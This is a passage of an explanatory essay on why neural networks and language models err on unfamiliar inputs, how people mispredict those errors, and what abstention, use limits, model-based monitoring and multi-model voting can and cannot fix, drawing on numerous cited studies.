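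Measuring *e*ₒᵤₜ in real use takes a lot of data. If engineers log 1,000 cases and 2% are unfamiliar, they have 20 to learn from. If the network gets eight of these wrong, the best estimate of *e*ₒᵤₜ is 40%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The 20 cases may also be unfamiliar in different ways and be no help in predicting how the network will handle the next one. A kind of case that never appears in 3,000 logged cases could still make up one case in 1,000, which is 1,000 cases a day for a service that handles a million requests daily.

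The share *q* is hard to estimate because people can't easily tell what is unfamiliar to a network. A leopard-print sofa, for example, looks ordinary to us. People also influence *q* by choosing what to ask, as Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, it gets a third of them wrong, while the weaker model, used only for arithmetic, gets none wrong.

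Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements from people who saw how a model had answered one question and then updated their expectations about a different one. The researchers used these judgements to simulate people's expectations of eight language models. When users relied on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4's performance matched expectations best. When users required 99% confidence, GPT-4 did worst, but it scored 0.379 against the best model's 0.392, a small difference given that the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions. The ranking is therefore weak evidence, and the models are old. The reasoning behind it is more important, because it implies that impressive answers can raise *q* by encouraging people to use a model more widely.

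### Errors that people don't foresee

Supervisors look for mistakes where they expect them. A driving instructor watches how a learner approaches a roundabout, but doesn't check whether the learner can tell a lorry from a bridge. If a network makes errors that no person would make, its supervisor may miss them because they aren't looking for them.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few exam questions can test someone's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake. If a model's misunderstandings follow other patterns, it could pass the exam without understanding the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding,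 after the fake Potemkin villages.

In a test on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When asked to recognise examples, they were wrong just over a quarter of the time, which is reported as a 55% failure rate because the scale counts guessing as 100%.

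Mancoridis and colleagues treat it as true by definition that anyone who passes a good exam on a concept can use it. But many people can explain iambic pentameter and would struggle to write a sonnet in it, so people may share some of the models' gap between explaining a concept and producing examples of it. The models' failures to recognise examples are more surprising, although the models date from early 2025 or before.

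In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people can foresee a model's errors. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though their confidence fell with difficulty about half as steeply as when they predicted another person's answers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

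Recent models can still surprise us in this way. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual problems, many of which involve counting shapes or regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, though its strong results in reasoning and coding gave little reason to expect such a low score. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

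Other evidence suggests that people can foresee some failures. In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the outcomes of scientific experiments. They did better on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to answer, and these ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own confidence did. So how hard people find a question is a useful guide to model accuracy for some tasks and useless for others. A supervisor needs to find out which kind of task they have before relying on intuition.

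### Instructions that use human concepts

People give networks instructions in words such as "harmful", "private" and "fair". Suppose a company tells an AI assistant to keep private information out of a report on its car park. Home addresses are easy to recognise as private, but a table of parking times is harder, because it might reveal that one employee drives to a hospital every Tuesday. A model that has learned the usual examples of private information, but not what makes them private, might include the table.

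*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. Its analogy is a young child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after seeing someone pour the same amount into each. An adult and the child might both want to share the juice fairly but disagree about whether they had done so.

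An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), shows how a machine could misread what a person wants. In its main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise she can cut through it.

We can put invented numbers on the example. Suppose a machine initially considers each preference equally likely, and assumes that Alice follows her preference 95% of the time when she thinks both places are open to her. On one trip, the bakery is accessible from the street and she goes there. On two others, she would have to cut through the building, and she buys fast food. If the machine assumes that she knows about the building, it compares

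prefers the bakery: 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002

prefers fast food: 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045

and concludes that there is only a 5% chance she prefers the bakery. Now suppose it allows a 50% chance that she thinks the building is closed, in which case fast food was her only option on those two trips. The comparison becomes

prefers the bakery: 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5) ≈ 0.476

prefers fast food: 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.95² + 0.5) ≈ 0.048

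and the chance that she prefers the bakery rises to 91%. The researchers' simulations gave the same kind of result. They also asked 100 people to interpret similar routes, and their judgements were closer to those of the program that considered what the walker had understood.

This shows that ignoring how someone thinks about a situation can lead to wrong conclusions about their values, but not how often this happens outside a simulated grid. Alice's problem also looks more like a missing fact about a building than a missing concept.

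There is little direct evidence about words like "harmful". *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) notes that the meaning of "harmless" can vary between models and people, and from person to person. To show that a model's concept is the problem, researchers would have to find that its judgments of new cases differ from people's judgments more than people's judgments differ from one another.

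Rane and colleagues also mention an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. They say the car did not understand the concept of someone crossing the street without a crosswalk. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that missing grounding was the cause. A self-driving car has sensors and acts on what they detect, so it has more contact with the world than a text-only model. Its engineers could instead have left such pedestrians out of its categories or training examples.

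### Fluent language and assumed understanding

Someone who gives good advice about tying up a boat has usually handled a rope, so it makes sense to infer experience from what a person says. That inference depends on the speaker having a body, and a language model can give the same advice without having handled anything. This could contribute to harm even if most of the advice is good, because listeners may assume that the model also knows what a fraying rope feels like.

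People have credited chatbots with understanding since the first one, ELIZA. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) recounts that ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, called this "powerful delusional thinking". *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that trust now depends more on cues such as fluent, coherent language than on transparency or accountability.

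Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell a model's good answers from its bad ones. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher in 75% to 78% of pairs. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations did not convey it.

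In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People's judgements improved when the researchers selected explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a doubtful answer. Most participants were not experts in the subjects, and the newest model tested was a version of GPT-4o. Still, the result suggests that part of the problem is how explanations are worded, which companies can change without giving models bodies.

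People also expect models to choose as humans do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid participants to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in decisions about risk, patience and generosity. In every decision, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

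He and colleagues show mathematically that, because of this mistake, improving a model can leave its users worse off. Suppose an investor wants to put $40 into a risky fund, and the model would put in $90. The investor expects only half of this $50 difference, and so predicts that the model will put in $65. If the loss from a wrong amount is the square of the error, the investor expects delegating to result in a loss of 25² = 625. Deciding alone would take time and effort equivalent to a loss of 400, so the investor doesn't delegate.

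A better model would put in $70. The investor now predicts $55, for an expected loss of 15² = 225, and delegates. But the actual loss is 30² = 900, more than twice the loss from deciding alone.

A friendly manner can increase trust as well. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people talked to chatbots that differed in warmth, competence and empathy. Warmth and competence both predicted trust. But *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that a more humanlike design made a chatbot seem more humanlike without making it seem more intelligent or competent. People may therefore like a chatbot's manner without overestimating its abilities. That experiment varied the chatbot's design and sociability, so it didn't isolate the effect of fluency on people's judgements.

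### When human-like concepts are unnecessary

A network can be reliable without having human concepts, and its unusual pattern of errors can even be an advantage. Dreyfuss and Raux divided some of their mathematics problems into those that people find easy and those that people find hard.

| Who answers | Easy for people | Hard for people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
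| ChatGPT | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| People on the easy set, ChatGPT on the hard set | 78% | 66% | 72% |

Using both people and ChatGPT works best because ChatGPT's errors don't follow the human pattern, but people need to know where each does better. After 60 practice decisions, 34% of participants gave all the problems to ChatGPT when the researchers presented it in a humanlike way, compared with 15% when they presented it as a black box. Using ChatGPT for everything lowered performance by 6 percentage points, but not using it at all would have lowered performance by more than 21.

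In an open-ended setting, strange errors can lead people to trust a system too much, but they can also lead people to reject a good one. In another of their experiments, parents saw wrong answers from a generally accurate parenting-advice chatbot. Asked which car seat to buy, the chatbot might discuss where to install it, or it might discuss baby food. Both answers are useless, but the stranger kind reduced parents' confidence 80% more.

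Features that people don't use can also be more accurate than the ones they do. Rane and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players with a move that he said no human would have made. Go is a favourable case because its rules never change and the result shows whether a move worked. The metal token that one hospital placed on its X-rays also helped predict pneumonia, until doctors used the system elsewhere. An unfamiliar feature deserves trust as long as its connection with the right answer stays the same in the new setting, and accuracy in the old setting doesn't show that it will.

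We already trust people whose senses differ from ours. A pianist may hire a blind tuner because every piano the tuner has worked on has come back in tune, without asking how the tuner imagines the inside of a piano. This is a good argument against requiring networks to have human-like representations. The tuner's record is a useful guide because the next piano will be much like the previous ones, and a tuner asked to repair a church organ would probably admit to knowing nothing about organs. We can trust a network on its record in the same way, but only for the kinds of case the record covers, and the network may give no warning when a case falls outside them.

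### Tests on unfamiliar cases

Because ordinary tests measure only *e*ᵢₙ, developers need to test networks on cases that differ from the training data in known ways. They could train a medical classifier on scans from nine hospitals and test it on a tenth, then repeat this with a different hospital left out each time. The results would show how much accuracy usually falls at a new hospital, but they would not cover every unexpected change, such as a new type of scanner.

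Results for each kind of change should be reported separately, since an average error rate of 40% could combine 5% for new lighting with 75% for new camera angles. Networks' accuracy also tends to vary more than people's, as Xu and colleagues found across different kinds of image distortion.

With an estimate of *e*ₒᵤₜ, users can work out how many unfamiliar cases they can tolerate. If they can accept an overall error rate of 5%, the highest acceptable share is

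*q* = (0.05 − *e*ᵢₙ) / (*e*ₒᵤₜ − *e*ᵢₙ) = 0.04 / 0.39 ≈ 10%

for the network in the first example. If *e*ₒᵤₜ is really 60%, the limit falls to about 7%. These limits treat all errors as equally harmful, so they need to be much stricter if the unfamiliar cases are also the dangerous ones.

### Recognising unfamiliar cases and abstaining

A network doesn't have to answer unfamiliar cases correctly if it can recognise them and pass them to a person. Suppose it passes on a share *d* of unfamiliar cases and mistakenly passes on a share *a* of familiar ones. Its remaining errors, as a share of all cases, are

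(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) × *e*ᵢₙ + *q*(1 − *d*) × *e*ₒᵤₜ

With *q* at 20%, *d* at 90% and *a* at 5%, this is about 1.6%, down from 8.8%. People would have to handle 22% of the cases. The calculation assumes that undetected unfamiliar cases are no harder than detected ones, which may be optimistic.

Language models have not been very good at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested them on 20 sets of questions, including some that lacked necessary information or rested on false assumptions. Even the best models struggled, and larger models did no better. Training models to reason at length made their answers more accurate but made them worse at abstaining. A carefully written instruction helped somewhat.

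One reason may be that models don't act on information they already have. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models often represent internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. If so, training might help. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer in a fixed format that software can easily detect. The evaluation used 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. Including answerable prompts matters because a model that refused everything would avoid wrong answers but be useless.

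However, an unanswerable question is different from an unfamiliar input. A question with a missing number may look familiar, while a leopard-print sofa has a correct answer that a network gets wrong. Good results on AbstentionBench would show that a model can recognise defective questions, but not that it can detect inputs unlike its training data.

### Limiting use and monitoring results

Users can also reduce *q* directly by limiting what a network does. A shop could let its chatbot answer questions about opening hours and deliveries, and send everything else to its staff. This makes the setting less open-ended, but it also gives up some of what makes a general-purpose model useful. The shop would have to enforce the limit, because people who get good answers about deliveries will start asking about refunds. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a field experiment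 in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. Users may therefore not notice when they have crossed the limit.

Monitoring can catch mistakes after they happen and reveal whether *q* is rising, but if the monitor is another model, it can fail too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, as reviewers of long tasks that other AI systems had attempted. On a measure that combines how many failures a reviewer catches with how many of its warnings are correct, the reviewers scored about 88% for computer tasks but only about 70% for software engineering. Some raised too many false alarms, while others missed real failures. The reviewers were much worse at finding where a task had gone wrong, and two of them located the exact point in fewer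 than one in five software tasks.

An imperfect monitor is still useful when someone can reverse the mistake. It can stop a faulty program before release, but it can't recall medicine that a patient has already taken. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) similarly argues that developers should aim to make failures detectable and interpretable as well as rarer.

### When several models agree

Asking several models the same question is a limited way to check an answer, because models don't make their errors independently. If they did, and each of 15 models had a 75% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote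 often failed to select it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The same problem affects forecasts. If the errors of *n* forecasters have the same spread and any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as precise as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By this formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and 100 such models would be worth only 1.3. The researchers give a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters and 100 people are worth 4.8. The human range comes from other research, and surprising events make all forecasters err in the same direction, so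 the comparison is only approximate.

Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. If models depart from human judgement in the same way, as they did in their associations for abstract words, comparing them with each other can't reveal the departure, and their agreement may make people more confident in the wrong answer.

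A check on a model's answer is more useful when it doesn't depend on the same training. A user can run a program to see whether it works, weigh a parcel, or ask a specialist who hasn't seen the answer. Comparing the answers of the four models that read "cirto" as "grito" would have seemed to confirm the mistake, but anyone could have found it by reading the letters one by one.
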